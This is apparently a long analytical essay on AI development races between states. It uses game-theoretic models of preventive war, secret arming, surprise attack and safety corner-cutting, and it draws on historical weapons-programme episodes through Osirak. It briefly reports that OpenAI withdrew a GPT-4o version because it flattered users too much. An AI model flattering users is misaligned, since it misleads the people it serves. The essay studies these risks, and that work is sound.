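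Suppose A and B share a prize worth 100 every year, such as the income from a region. A war would permanently destroy a fifth of it, and the winner would keep the remaining 80 a year. B has a 70% chance of winning a war today, so it could expect 0.7 × 80 = 56 a year from fighting. But A's AI research will raise A's chance of winning from 30% to 80% within a year. A could then expect 0.8 × 80 = 64 a year from fighting and would refuse to accept less, which leaves at most 36 for B.

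If B's leaders look twenty years ahead, attacking now is worth 20 × 56 = 1,120 to them. The most A can credibly offer is the whole prize in the first year and 36 in each of the next nineteen, or 784 in total. B therefore attacks, even though it knows everything about A. Both sides would do better if B kept 60 a year throughout, but A would break that agreement as soon as it was strong enough.

A slower rise makes a deal possible. If A's chance of winning rose by five percentage points a year for ten years, A could give B 80 a year during those years and 36 a year afterwards. B would get 1,160, slightly more than it would get by attacking, and neither side would gain by starting a war at any later point. This would not work in a fast take-off, because A would become strong before it had given B enough to make waiting worthwhile.

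If the shift happens in a single step and both states care a great deal about the distant future, Powell's condition for war is:

rise in A's chance of winning × share of the prize that survives war > share that war destroys

If war would destroy a fifth of the prize, a rise of more than 25 percentage points is enough. If it would destroy a third, the rise has to exceed 50 points, and if it would destroy half or more, no rise is large enough. A state that expected a nuclear war to ruin most of what it was fighting for would therefore have no reason of this kind to start one.

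Powell finds the same mechanism behind pre-emptive war. A state that negotiates when it could strike gives its enemy the chance to strike first, which shifts power towards the enemy just as new weapons would.

Powell uses Britain's decision to fight Germany in 1939 as an example of a war that better information did not prevent. For most of the 1930s, British leaders were unsure what Hitler wanted and kept making concessions. After he occupied what was left of Czechoslovakia, they became more certain of his aims and concluded that they could not satisfy him.

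Powell also describes another reason for a preventive attack, the cost of staying armed. In 1953 President Eisenhower wrote to his secretary of state that he feared the expense of deterring the Soviet Union would lead to war or to some form of dictatorship if the United States had to bear it indefinitely. A state that expected to spend heavily on AI for decades to keep level with its rival might reason similarly.

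The evidence that shifting power causes wars is weaker than the mathematical case for it. Powell, in *Commitment Problems and Shifting Power as a Cause of Conflict*, concedes that the strongest statistical support comes from American state politics, where parties that expect to lose power make their policies harder to reverse. He also wonders how often military power shifts abruptly, since a state that is falling behind can usually spend more on weapons. Spending more would help less in a fast take-off, because B could not build chip factories within a few months.

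### What if the rival can arm in secret?

In the example above, A's rise simply happens. But Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro argue in "Known Unknowns", a 2014 article in *International Organization*, that most large and rapid shifts in power come from a decision to arm. If so, B can try to influence that decision.

If B can see A arming, A knows that B will attack before the weapons are ready. This threat of preventive war deters A from arming, so B has no reason to attack.

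If A can arm in secret, it may hope to finish its weapons before B can stop it. A would always be tempted to try this if B never attacked without proof. B may therefore attack on suspicion alone, and some of the states it attacks will not have been arming.

Debs and Monteiro also find that the more effective preventive attacks are, the more likely they are to hit a state that was not arming. This is because a state that can attack effectively needs less suspicion before doing so, and its threats deter more of its rivals from arming.

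Suppose that a strike costs B 20 and that, if it works, it averts a loss of 100. With a success rate of 70%, a strike pays if:

chance that the programme exists × 0.7 × 100 > 20

B should then strike once it thinks a secret programme is more than about 29% likely. Other success rates give other thresholds:

| Chance that a strike works | Suspicion at which a strike begins to pay | Chance that a state under that much suspicion is innocent |
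|---|---|---|
| 30% | 67% | 33% |
| 50% | 40% | 60% |
| 70% | 29% | 71% |
| 90% | 22% | 78% |

Better means of attack can also weaken deterrence. *When Deterrence Fails* (Schram, 2020) studies limited strikes and sabotage that slow a rival's rise without a full war. If B is known to be good at these, A may expect sabotage instead of war and invest more in new weapons than it would otherwise dare. But A can misjudge how much B will tolerate, so the result may be more sabotage, or the war that sabotage was meant to prevent. This is a possible weakness of MAIM, since a leader that expected only sabotage might decide to take the risk.

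### How much does finding nothing prove?

B would normally send spies to look before it attacked. Suppose B initially thinks a secret programme is 35% likely, which is enough to justify a strike with a 70% chance of success. Suppose also that its spies sometimes miss a real programme but never report one that does not exist.

In 1,000 such cases, the programme would be real in 350. Spies who detect 60% of real programmes would miss 140 of these. They would also find nothing in the 650 cases where there is no programme. If the spies find nothing, the chance that the programme is real is therefore 140 out of 790, or 18%, and B no longer has reason to strike.

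Spies who detect only 10% of real programmes would miss 315 of the 350. After an empty report, the chance of a real programme is still 315 out of 965, or 33%. B strikes, even though its target is twice as likely not to have a programme as to have one. An empty report would prevent the attack only if the spies could detect at least 26% of real programmes.

Repeated searches help if each has an independent chance of success. If three searches each had a 10% chance of detecting a real programme and all found nothing, B's suspicion would fall to 28%, just below the threshold. But if the programme consists of better software in an ordinary data centre, a hundred more satellite images may add nothing to the first.

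Reassurance also goes out of date. If A had a 15% chance of starting a programme each month, B's suspicion would rise from 18% to 30% after one month, just above the threshold again.

### When the suspect refuses inspection

A state with no secret programme could in principle open its facilities to inspectors. *Attacking the unknown weapons of a potential bomb builder* (Jelnov, Tauman and Zeckhauser, 2017) includes this option in a model of a state that may be building a nuclear weapon. Some states lose little by admitting inspectors, but others would rather be attacked, perhaps because their rulers would lose face at home or reveal weakness to other enemies, as Saddam Hussein feared before the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The attacker does not know which kind of state it faces.

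In their numerical example, B's spies are right 80% of the time, whether or not A is building a bomb. If A loses little by opening its facilities, it does so and avoids an attack. So if A refuses, B can infer that A is the kind of state that never admits inspectors, and such states build the bomb 82% of the time. If the spies then correctly report that there is no bomb, B's estimate of the chance of one falls only to 53%.

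B attacks 37.5% of the time after such a report, partly to discourage A from building the bomb and hoping the spies will miss it. If the spies mistakenly report a bomb, B always attacks. Overall, an innocent state that refuses inspection has a 50% chance of being attacked.

If the spies' accuracy rises to 90% in the same formulas, A builds the bomb only 11% of the time. B never attacks after a report of no bomb, and it attacks an innocent A less than 10% of the time. Even a state that would lose little by admitting inspectors now refuses them, because it has less to fear from refusing. Jelnov and colleagues conclude that a suspected state may benefit from leaking information that makes its enemy's intelligence more accurate.

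Their model assumes that an inspection is conclusive. That is more realistic for a bomb factory than for an AI laboratory, where tests can miss some of what a system can do. An innocent AI developer would also have good reason to refuse an inspection, since inspectors might learn its training methods. B should therefore treat a refusal as weaker evidence of guilt than if only guilty states had something to hide, though frightened officials might not do so.

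### Fear of the other side's fear

So far only B has thought of attacking. But if A suspects that B is about to strike, A may want to strike first, and B may then fear A's attack. The economist Thomas Schelling analysed this problem in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (1958), which became a chapter of *The Strategy of Conflict* (1980 edition). He imagined an armed householder meeting an armed burglar at night. Both would prefer the burglar to leave quietly, but either might shoot because he thinks the other is about to.

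Schelling found that mutual fear does not build up and lead to an attack if both sides calculate calmly and know the basic risks. Suppose each state values peace at 100, a successful surprise attack at 50, a simultaneous attack at 0, and suffering a surprise attack at −50. A believes there is a 20% chance that B will attack irrationally or by accident. Attacking is then worth 0.8 × 50 = 40 to A, while waiting is worth 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 50 = 70, so A waits. B can work this out, so A's fear gives B no extra reason to fear A.

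In this model, if the chance of an irrational attack were above 50%, A would strike first. B would know this and attack as well, so mutual fear would make war certain. If the chance were lower, mutual fear would add no danger.

The threshold falls when surprise is more valuable. If a successful surprise attack were worth 90 and suffering one were worth −90, a 10% chance of an irrational attack would be enough to make both sides strike. Some AI weapons might make surprise more valuable, for example if a state thought they would let the attacker disable the other side's forces before it could respond.

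Fear can build up gradually when people react to it nervously instead of calculating. The more frightened the householder looks, the more frightened the burglar becomes. Schelling also describes how this can happen to sensible governments through their warning systems. A government that worries more about a surprise attack can order its forces to respond to weaker signs of one. It is then less likely to miss a real attack but more likely to launch its own after a false alarm. Its rival sees the greater danger and may do the same.

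A hidden jump in AI could start such a cycle even if A had no plan to attack. If B thought A might soon be able to blind its radars or disrupt its communications, B might prepare to launch missiles on less evidence of an attack. A would then have more reason to fear an accidental launch and might do the same.

Schelling points out that a state can make itself safer by reducing its ability to surprise its enemy, provided the enemy can see that it has done so. It may even gain by paying to improve the enemy's warning system.

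### Where AI fits these models poorly

In these examples a successful strike removes the danger, and Jelnov and colleagues explicitly assume that B can destroy the bomb. A strike on an AI programme might not remove the danger, because a trained model is a file and A could keep copies where B does not know about them. A's researchers would also remember their methods. Bombing the data centres could still slow A down badly, because A would need chips to run the copies and develop better models.

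If copying cut the chance that a strike would work from 70% to 25%, B would have to be 80% sure that the programme existed for a strike to be worthwhile. If the chance of success were 20% or lower, a strike would not be worthwhile even if B were certain. A strike that only delayed A would be worth less than one that stopped it, unless B could use the time to catch up.

The cost of 20 is also too low if the target has nuclear weapons. Debs and Monteiro, like Jelnov and colleagues, study a strong state considering an attack on a weak one. Suppose a strike on A carried a 2% chance of nuclear retaliation, which would cost B 1,000. The expected cost would double to 40, and B would need to be 57% sure before striking. With a 5% chance of retaliation, the expected cost would be 70, and B would gain nothing by striking even if it were certain.

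But if B expected A's AI to neutralise B's nuclear deterrent, it might put the loss at 1,000 instead of 100. A strike with a 70% success rate would then be worthwhile at any suspicion above 10%, even with the 5% chance of retaliation. B's decision therefore depends heavily on whether it thinks AI could give A a decisive strategic advantage.

Deterrence also requires whoever decides to build the weapon to fear the attack. A threat against the US government would restrain American AI companies only if the government took it seriously, knew what the companies were doing and could make them stop.

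Finally, the United States and China each know that the other has an AI programme. Each would have to judge whether the other's ordinary commercial research had turned into something much more dangerous, and the other state might not know either.

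## Does knowing more about a rival make a race safer?

Rivals in a race to build powerful AI may go to war or attack an innocent state because they know too little about each other. The winner may also neglect safety in its hurry and build a system that harms everyone. Information about a rival can reduce one of these dangers while increasing the other.

### Trading safety for speed

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, model a race that teams can win by taking risks. Chance gives each team a capability between 0 and some maximum, µ. The team then chooses a level of safety between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Precautions slow it down:

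score = capability − safety

The team with the highest score builds the first AI, and that team's safety level is the probability that the AI works. A winner with a safety level of 0.7 therefore has a 30% chance of causing a disaster. The losers' precautions make no difference, because the outcome depends only on the winner's AI.

A team gets 1 if it wins and its AI works, and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever caused it. If another team wins and its AI works, the team gets 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Rendall and colleagues fear that officials could come close to seeing a rival's success that way, and accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if falling behind seemed worse.

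The maximum µ shows how much skill matters compared with skipping safety precautions. If µ is 4, a very able team can take every precaution and still beat a weak team that takes none. If µ is close to 0, skill hardly matters, and the teams take almost no precautions.

With two teams, the equilibrium (where each team makes its best choice given the other's) depends on what the teams know. No safety level can exceed 1.

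| What the teams know | Safety level |
|---|---|
| Neither team's capability, not even their own | µ ÷ 2e |
| Only their own capability | own capability ÷ (1 + e) |
| Both capabilities | for the leader, its lead ÷ e |

The last rule comes from the weaker team's temptation to overtake. If the leader is ahead by 0.2 and chooses a safety level of 0.4, the weaker team would have to cut its own safety to just under 0.2 to win, so winning would be worth slightly less than 0.2 to it. With enmity at 0.5, letting the leader win is worth 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2, so the weaker team doesn't try to overtake. If the leader chose any higher safety level, the weaker team would try.

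### Two teams, close together and far apart

Suppose µ is 2, enmity is 1, team A has a capability of 1.4 and team B has 1.2. If each knows only its own capability, A chooses a safety level of 0.7 and B chooses 0.6. A wins with a 30% chance of disaster. If they know each other's capabilities, A sees that its lead is only 0.2 and has to cut its safety to 0.2 to stay in front. It still wins, but the chance of disaster rises to 80%.

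If B's capability is 0.4 instead, the same disclosure makes the race safer. A sees that it leads by 1.0, takes every precaution and runs no risk. Without the disclosure, A doesn't know how weak B is and again runs a 30% risk.

Averaged over all the capabilities the two teams might have, the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give these chances of disaster:

| Enmity | µ | Teams know nothing | Teams know their own capability | Teams know both |
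|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 1 | 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

Complete ignorance is the safest condition in every row. A team that knows nothing about its strength has an even chance of winning anyway, so cutting corners may only make its own victory more dangerous. This result has little practical use because a government cannot keep its laboratories from knowing what they can do.

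The last two columns are the more useful ones to compare. Armstrong and colleagues conclude that danger increases with information, but they note that openness between rivals can make the race safer when enmity is low and skill matters little, as in the bottom row.

Openness compares worse with secrecy when skill matters more. When µ, the importance of skill, doubles between the second and third rows, the risk falls to a quarter if capabilities are private but only to about half if they are public. With private information, the winner takes big risks only if it is weak, and a weak team wins only if the other is weak too. With public information, even two strong teams will take big risks if their capabilities happen to be close.

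### What if the better team can lose?

In this model the team with the higher score always wins, even if it is ahead by a hair. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, keep the same choices and payoffs but let luck play a part. A state's chance of winning depends on its lead in the score and on m, the "decisiveness" of the race:

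chance of winning = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−m × lead))

With a lead of 0.2, a state wins 55% of the time if decisiveness (m) is 1, 77% if it is 6 and 98% if it is 20. Low values suit early research, when nobody knows which approach will work, and high values suit a race in which the remaining steps are clear.

Decisiveness (m) usually makes a race more dangerous because it increases the reward for cutting corners. Suppose two states have equal scores and one gives up 0.1 of safety. Its chance of winning rises from 50% to 55% if m is 2, which is hardly worth the risk, but to 88% if m is 20.

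States that learn they are far apart compete less, while states that learn they are close cut corners to win. In a race that depends largely on luck, cutting corners gains even close rivals little, so the calming effect is stronger and public information is safer than private. In a decisive race with enough enmity, public information can be more dangerous. In the main example, with enmity of 0.9 and µ of 1.44, it becomes more dangerous when m reaches 6.

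The switch does not make disclosure disastrous. As m approaches infinity, the model becomes the one by Armstrong and colleagues, whose formulas give a risk of about 49% for this example whether information is private or public. With enmity of 1 and µ of 2, disclosure would raise the risk in that limit from 33% to 42%. How much disclosure raises the risk depends heavily on quantities that nobody has measured for AI.

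Emery-Xu and colleagues use the atomic bomb to show how decisiveness can grow. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and scientists in rival countries were still publishing important results on fission. By 1942 the United States could forecast fairly accurately how long the remaining work would take, and its spending rose sharply. AI may follow a similar path. A fast take-off would probably be very decisive, because a small lead in automated research could grow quickly. Rivals who learned during the take-off that they were only weeks apart would therefore be under great pressure to skip tests.

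Emery-Xu and colleagues also consider a race in which the loser's carelessness, as well as the winner's, can cause a disaster. Each state takes fewer precautions in this version, because it carries the full burden of its own caution while its rival shares the benefit. This version fits AI better than the basic one, because a company in second place also runs powerful internal models and could lose control of one.

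### Rivals who can respond

In both models, states choose their precautions once and cannot react to each other's choices. The models therefore omit one of the main reasons to watch a rival, which is to check that it is holding back.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, model two AI firms that can change speed at any time. They suggest that their results might also apply to the United States and China. In the model, a disaster that would end both firms' profits becomes possible once the leading firm's AI gets ahead of safety research. At intermediate levels of risk, each firm may be willing to go slowly as long as the other does, because speeding up would set off a race.

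Hidden internal models weaken this threat. Suppose safety research advances at half the top speed of AI development and firms keep new models hidden for six months. A firm that cheats can gain a lead worth three months of full-speed progress before its rival notices. With a delay of twelve months, it can gain six. If the delay is long enough, firms gain by cheating and mutual restraint breaks down. Transparency does not affect restraint when the risk is very low, because firms race anyway, or when the risk is high enough that firms can hold back without watching each other.

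Faster information can also make a race less safe. In *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), stopping is permanent, and each firm fears that its rival may be a fanatic who will never stop. If news of a stop travels too slowly, both firms may race until there is a disaster. But a firm that expects to hear quickly takes less risk by waiting for the other to stop first. When trust is moderate, somewhat faster news can therefore eliminate an equilibrium in which both would have stopped at once, while much faster news restores it.

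A developer may also reveal its progress without meaning to. In *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals*, Ding (2026) studies a laboratory that publicly warns of a dangerous capability and gives evidence that others can verify. The warning helps defenders, for instance by showing them which software to repair. But a competitor can also infer from it that the laboratory has probably advanced, and may speed up to catch it.

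A laboratory's safety warning can make its rival accelerate. Laboratories with the most valuable leads lose most when this happens, so they stay silent more often. Rewarding laboratories for reporting produces more warnings, but it can also make each warning more likely to cause an acceleration. Over part of the range that Ding analyses, doubling the total benefit of reporting doubles both the number of warnings and the chance that each one makes the rival accelerate, so accelerations quadruple. Yet if a laboratory's only reason to warn is to prevent an accident that would hurt it too, its warnings reduce the overall risk, because it would keep quiet if it expected the rival's reaction to do more harm than the warning did good.

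There is at least one sign that AI companies react this way. According to Ding, OpenAI reported that it started work on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, within days of hearing rumours of a breakthrough elsewhere. This involved more effort, but not necessarily less attention to safety.

There is little experimental evidence on this question. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), pairs of volunteers chose repeatedly between a safe move of one step and an unsafe move of 1.5 steps. The unsafe move gave a larger immediate reward but made the player more likely to suffer a setback after winning or drawing. Players chose it more often after their opponent had done so, and there were signs that falling behind also encouraged it. These findings were exploratory, as the researchers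 looked for them after their planned hypotheses had failed. The effect of race position was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest analyses. All the players could also see their opponents' moves, so the experiment cannot show whether they would have played more safely without that information.

### Would a faster race be steadier?

Two contributors to the collection by Kreps and colleagues disagree about whether governments should want AGI to arrive quickly. Sarah Kreps thinks the most dangerous time is the long period before it arrives, when states know that something transformative is coming but cannot tell how close a rival is. The longer this period lasts, the more chances they have to misjudge each other. She concludes that faster progress could be more stable, as long as other states can see it.

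Kreps adds that AGI could prevent crises. Governments could use it to simulate how an adversary would interpret a blockade or sanctions, and rivals whose systems gave similar forecasts would be less likely to surprise each other. This would require leaders to trust those forecasts in a crisis, and she admits that such systems could also reinforce mistaken assumptions.

Her argument depends on two assumptions. The first is moderate transparency, meaning that important governments and competing companies can follow test results, the scale of training and similar signs of progress. METR's heavily redacted report on Anthropic only partly met this condition, and the scale of training is a poor guide to improvements in software.

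Without transparency, faster research shortens the dangerous period but raises the risk in each year of it. Suppose AGI is twenty years away at the current pace, and research becomes five times faster. The wait shrinks to four years, but the same delay before release hides five times as much progress. If the yearly risk of war rose in proportion, from 1% to 5%, the total risk would be about 18% either way. Speed would help only if the yearly risk rose by a smaller factor than the pace of research. Kreps's argument holds if openness keeps the hidden lead small, but then much of the safety comes from the openness.

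Kreps also assumed in 2025 that full AGI was 15 to 30 years off. Hurrying is more useful if the alternative is decades of suspicion. If the forecasters who expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 are right, the period of suspicion will be short anyway, and shortening it by a year would also give governments a year less to prepare.

The end of that period might not bring clarity either. Kreps cites the nuclear crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba between 1945 and 1962 as examples of the effects of uncertainty, but these happened after the atomic bomb had arrived. In a fast take-off, states that had just agreed that a rival had AGI would immediately start to wonder how close that rival was to superintelligence.

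Miles Brundage sees speed itself as the danger. In the same collection, he predicted that by the end of 2027 computers would do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people. He argues that companies racing towards this point cut corners. Outside testers used to have months with some new models before release, but by 2025 they typically had days or weeks. The safety policies of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all allowed the companies to relax their safeguards if competitors did.

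Brundage acknowledges that better testing methods could explain part of the change. He replies that companies would then be fixing more of the known or easily discoverable faults before release, but OpenAI had to withdraw a version of its GPT-4o model because it flattered users too much. One withdrawn model is weak evidence of a trend, but the shorter testing times and the exceptions in company policies are what one would expect from the race models.

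Brundage also thinks that speed makes war more likely. He describes a "flash war", in which automated military systems react to each other so quickly that they do serious damage before any human can intervene. More information about the rival's laboratories would not prevent this. There would also be little time to develop safeguards like those of the Cold War. The superpowers took years to work out their ideas about deterrence, and they set up a hotline only after the Cuban missile crisis frightened them.

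Brundage makes the stronger case about accidents, because Kreps says little about them beyond the errors AI systems might make in a crisis. They disagree less about war than it seems, because Kreps wants speed only if it comes with openness, and Brundage wants states to be able to check each other's work. The editors of the collection suggest that much depends on whether competition makes openness less likely. If it does, a faster race would tend to destroy the openness that Kreps's argument requires.

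### Accidents and war can pull in opposite directions

The models by Armstrong et al. and Emery-Xu et al. address accidents, not war. A state that falls behind can take more risks or accept defeat, but it cannot attack the winner. Emery-Xu et al. mention that rivals may attack to stop a shift in power, but they deliberately set this possibility aside. By contrast, states in Fearon's and Powell's bargaining models can fight but never have to choose how carefully to build a weapon.

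| What the rival learns | Effect on safety in the race | Effect on the risk of war |
|---|---|---|
| The leader is only just ahead | Both sides may cut corners, especially in a decisive race | Falls if the rival had feared a much larger lead |
| The leader is far ahead | The leader can be careful and the rival has less reason to race | Falls if the rival can settle for less, rises if it expects the lead to keep growing |

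Suppose a state will strike a rival's AI programme if it thinks a dangerous breakthrough is more than 29% likely, as in one of the earlier examples, and it puts the chance at 35%. The rival can prevent the attack by proving that it has made no breakthrough and that the two programmes are level. But both sides will then know that the race is close, and they may drop precautions they would otherwise have kept.

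If the state thought there was only a 20% chance that its rival had made a breakthrough, it would not attack. Proof of a breakthrough might persuade the state to abandon a hopeless race, which would reduce the risk of an accident, or to strike while it still could. In Fearon's bargaining model, however, the same proof could prevent a war by prompting a better offer.

American officials can see more of China's best models than Chinese officials can see of America's, so none of the three information conditions quite matches the two countries' position. A leader that already knows its rival is far behind can be careful without disclosing anything. Disclosure would then mainly affect the rival, which might be neglecting safety in a race it has no chance of winning.

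## What happened with earlier secret weapons programmes?

The models described so far use invented numbers. States have also hidden real weapons programmes from each other, and historians now know fairly well what each side believed at the time. In six episodes since 1939, governments feared weapons that did not exist and failed to detect real ones. In one case they went to war over weapons that their enemy had destroyed twelve years earlier.

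### The atomic bomb, 1939–1949

The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard heard in January 1939 that scientists in Berlin had discovered nuclear fission. He soon wanted his colleagues to stop publishing research on it, so that Germany could not use their results to build a bomb. This idea was foreign to physicists, who believed that secrecy would slow and corrupt science (Physics Today, 1976). Enrico Fermi lost his temper when Szilard asked him to withhold a measurement of how graphite would behave in a reactor, but the result stayed unpublished.

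German physicists measured graphite themselves, got a discouraging result and gave up on it. That left them dependent on heavy water from a plant in Norway, which Norwegian saboteurs later attacked with Allied support. If this common account is right, keeping one measurement unpublished held the German project back considerably.

The secrecy also provided a clue to the Western bomb programme. In 1942 Georgy Flerov, a Soviet physicist serving as an army lieutenant, noticed that articles on nuclear physics had disappeared from recent foreign journals. He concluded that Western scientists were working on a bomb and wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet one, according to Scientific Russia's *В 1913 году родился русский физик Георгий Флёров*. The authorities recalled him from the front in 1943, after Soviet intelligence had confirmed that the West had a nuclear project.

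Soviet scientists had also learned from the articles before they stopped appearing. Drawing mostly on papers published abroad, Maslov (1941) told the Soviet defence commissar in *About Necessity to Organize Activities in the Use of Atomic Energy* that uranium-235 could sustain a chain reaction. To hide their interest completely, American physicists would have had to keep publishing harmless nuclear research while withholding the rest.

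The Allies badly overestimated the German project. Germany had discovered fission and still had Werner Heisenberg, one of the world's best physicists. But the Nazi government was slow to use the discovery, and Germany had no cyclotrons (machines for accelerating particles) when the United States had several. In 1942 German officials decided that they could not build a bomb in time to affect the war. Germany also had some fear of an American bomb. According to Literary Hub's *Inside the International Race to Invent the Atomic Bomb*, Heisenberg later said that this worry had made the Nazi government more interested in nuclear physics.

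In November 1944, Allied investigators captured the papers of German physicists in Strasbourg and learned that Germany was not close to having an atomic bomb. The discovery did not stop the Manhattan Project, the American effort to build one. Fear of Germany had been a main reason for starting the project, but the United States was also at war with Japan and had by then spent most of the money.

The Manhattan Project cost about $2 billion and employed more than 100,000 people, yet most members of Congress voted for the money without knowing its purpose. Officials briefed a handful of congressional leaders in 1944. Harry Truman, who had tried to look into the spending as a senator, learned the full story only after he became president in April 1945.

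Stalin knew much more, because several people inside the project were spying for him. *Soviet nuclear espionage in the USA during world War II* argues that Soviet spies obtained precise information about uranium enrichment, and that Igor Kurchatov, the head of the Soviet project, prepared the questions that an agent put to the Danish physicist Niels Bohr. Stalin showed little surprise when Truman told him in July 1945 that the United States had a new weapon of unusual force.

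The United States revealed that it had an atomic bomb by using it. In 1946 the army asked for the release of research withheld during the war, where this would not endanger national security (APS News, 2024). After overestimating Germany's progress towards a bomb, American officials underestimated the Soviet Union's. The CIA thought the Soviet Union would most probably have a bomb in mid-1953. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb on 29 August 1949, and an American aircraft picked up the fallout a few days later. The CIA repeated its 1953 date in a report of 20 September, three weeks after the test.

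For four years the United States was the only country with the atomic bomb. Some American officers favoured attacking the Soviet Union before it caught up, but Truman did not. Although the monopoly was public knowledge, American officials did not know how soon it would end, and Soviet officials could not know that Truman would let it end without attacking.

### The missile gap, 1957–1961

In the late 1950s the Soviet Union hid the weakness of its long-range missile force. It announced its first successful test of an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) in August 1957, and in October it launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. Many Americans concluded that the Soviet Union would soon have far more long-range missiles than the United States, but the first Soviet ICBM was so cumbersome that the Soviet military deployed it at only one operational site.

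In *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, the former CIA analysts Bird and Bird blame the misperception on Soviet secrecy and bluffing, poor intelligence and biased analysis. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev declared in February 1959 that his country was mass-producing ICBMs. A CIA paper that June accepted this as fact. The agency had no good source inside the missile programme, and the claim fitted what Soviet engineers had evidently achieved.

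The American military services disagreed about the size of the Soviet missile force. In 1960 the Army and Navy expected the Soviet Union to have about 50 ICBMs by the middle of 1961. The Air Force, whose budget would benefit most from a large Soviet threat, expected about 200. The Soviet Union had about four operational launchers by then, so even the lower estimate was about twelve times the real number. These estimates added to the American alarm, which CIA's *HISTORY OF THE 'MISSILE GAP'* (1968) attributes mainly to the shock of the Soviet successes that began in 1957.

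American spy planes photographed the Soviet test centres but could not cover most of the places where missiles might be. President Eisenhower also stopped the flights for sixteen months at the height of the controversy, partly because he hoped for an arms agreement. In August 1960 the first fully successful Corona reconnaissance satellite brought back more usable pictures of the Soviet Union than all 24 spy-plane flights combined.

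Satellite pictures did not immediately settle whether the Soviet Union had a large missile force. Analysts who believed it did could always say that the missiles were somewhere the satellites had not yet photographed. Bird and Bird describe the task as proving a negative, which required pictures of nearly every possible site. In the spring of 1961 Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel spying for the West, reported that Khrushchev had been bluffing.

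In September 1961, American intelligence agencies cut their estimate of Soviet missile launchers to between 10 and 25. Their report, which the State Department has since published as *National Intelligence Estimate, NIE 11–8/1–61, September 21*, said that they had good coverage of just over half of the areas where launchers were most likely to be. The head of Air Force intelligence dissented and kept to about 50. He argued partly that Soviet foreign policy was so aggressive that the country must have the missiles to support it, which meant he was treating Khrushchev's bluff as evidence that the missiles existed.

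The report confirmed earlier estimates that the Soviet Union had about 250 to 300 launchers for shorter-range missiles, most of them within range of Western Europe.

The United States had responded to the imaginary missile gap by starting or speeding up about a dozen strategic weapons programmes. By 1961, and probably by 1959, it was ahead in ICBMs. The corrected estimate exposed Khrushchev's bluff during a crisis over Berlin, and an American official announced the true balance in October 1961. A year later Khrushchev secretly sent shorter-range missiles to Cuba, which many historians think was partly because he had too few missiles that could reach the United States from Soviet territory. The better intelligence corrected a dangerous American mistake, but it may also have led the weaker side to take a desperate risk.

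### Project RYaN and Able Archer, 1981–1983

In the early 1980s the Soviet Union and its allies feared that the United States was gaining the ability to win a nuclear war. The KGB, the Soviet intelligence and security service, began a project to detect preparations for a surprise attack and named it RYaN, after the Russian for "nuclear missile attack". No attack was coming, but the KGB could not see Western leaders' intentions directly, so it drew up a list of outward signs. These included unusually full car parks at government buildings, large blood drives, the mass slaughter of livestock and museums closing to move their treasures.

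In November 1983 NATO held Able Archer 83, an annual exercise in which its commanders practised ordering the use of nuclear weapons. That year's exercise added new message formats and a simulated move through every stage from normal readiness to general alert. Some aircraft taxied out of their hangars carrying realistic dummy warheads.

In response, the Soviet military flew more than 36 intelligence missions, suspended nearly all other flights for a week and moved nuclear weapons to combat units by helicopter. Jones and Hoffman (2021) report in *Newly released documents shed light on 1983 nuclear war scare with Soviets* that fighter-bombers loaded with nuclear bombs stood on 24-hour alert in East Germany. Leonard Perroots, the intelligence chief of the US Air Force in Europe, saw signs of the alert and decided that American forces should not raise their own alert level.

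Historians disagree about how close this came to war. In 1984 American intelligence concluded that Soviet leaders had not feared an imminent attack. The president's intelligence advisory board rejected this view in 1990, after studying secret files and conducting more than 75 interviews. Its report, published in *The 1983 War Scare Declassified and For Real* (Jones, Blanton and Harper, 2015), found that the United States might have put relations with Moscow "on a hair trigger". The board praised Perroots's decision but called it lucky, because nobody had told him how frightened the Soviet military might be. It also faulted American analysts for assuming that Soviet leaders knew the United States would not start a war.

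The historian Simon Miles, in *The War Scare That Wasn't* (2020), thinks the danger is largely a myth. He found no sign in the archives of the Soviet Union's former allies that their leaders or Soviet leaders had considered striking first. RYaN was still a research project in 1983, and its list of 292 indicators was not complete until 1986. Most accounts of a near-war depend on one KGB officer, Oleg Gordievsky, who was secretly working for Britain. Memoirs by senior Soviet officials do not mention Able Archer, though several describe the shooting down of a Korean airliner two months earlier as very dangerous. Miles acknowledges that most of the KGB's own files are still closed.

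These two accounts are more compatible than they appear. Miles makes a good case that Soviet leaders were not about to attack, but the American records show that parts of the Soviet air force were preparing to use nuclear weapons. If both are right, the main danger was how American commanders would respond to the Soviet alert. Two senior CIA officials took the same view when they answered Perroots's criticisms in 1989. They said that another officer in his position might have recommended a precautionary alert, which could have led to serious escalation.

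The evidence about Able Archer is still incomplete more than forty years later, and some of it has become harder to find. According to the National Security Archive (2025), a research group that collects declassified documents, the Washington Post revealed that the State Department had deleted 15 pages about the exercise from an official history it had already published.

### Iraq, 1981–2003

In June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a nuclear reactor near Baghdad, to prevent Iraq from building a bomb. The reactor was not well suited to making plutonium for weapons, and its foreign suppliers would probably have cut off the fuel if Iraq had tried. Braut-Hegghammer's *Revisiting Osirak*, which draws on new Iraqi sources, found that Iraq had no nuclear weapons programme before the attack and started a secret one because of it. The loss of the reactor forced Iraq to take a slower and more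 difficult technical route, but ten years later it was close to being able to build a bomb.

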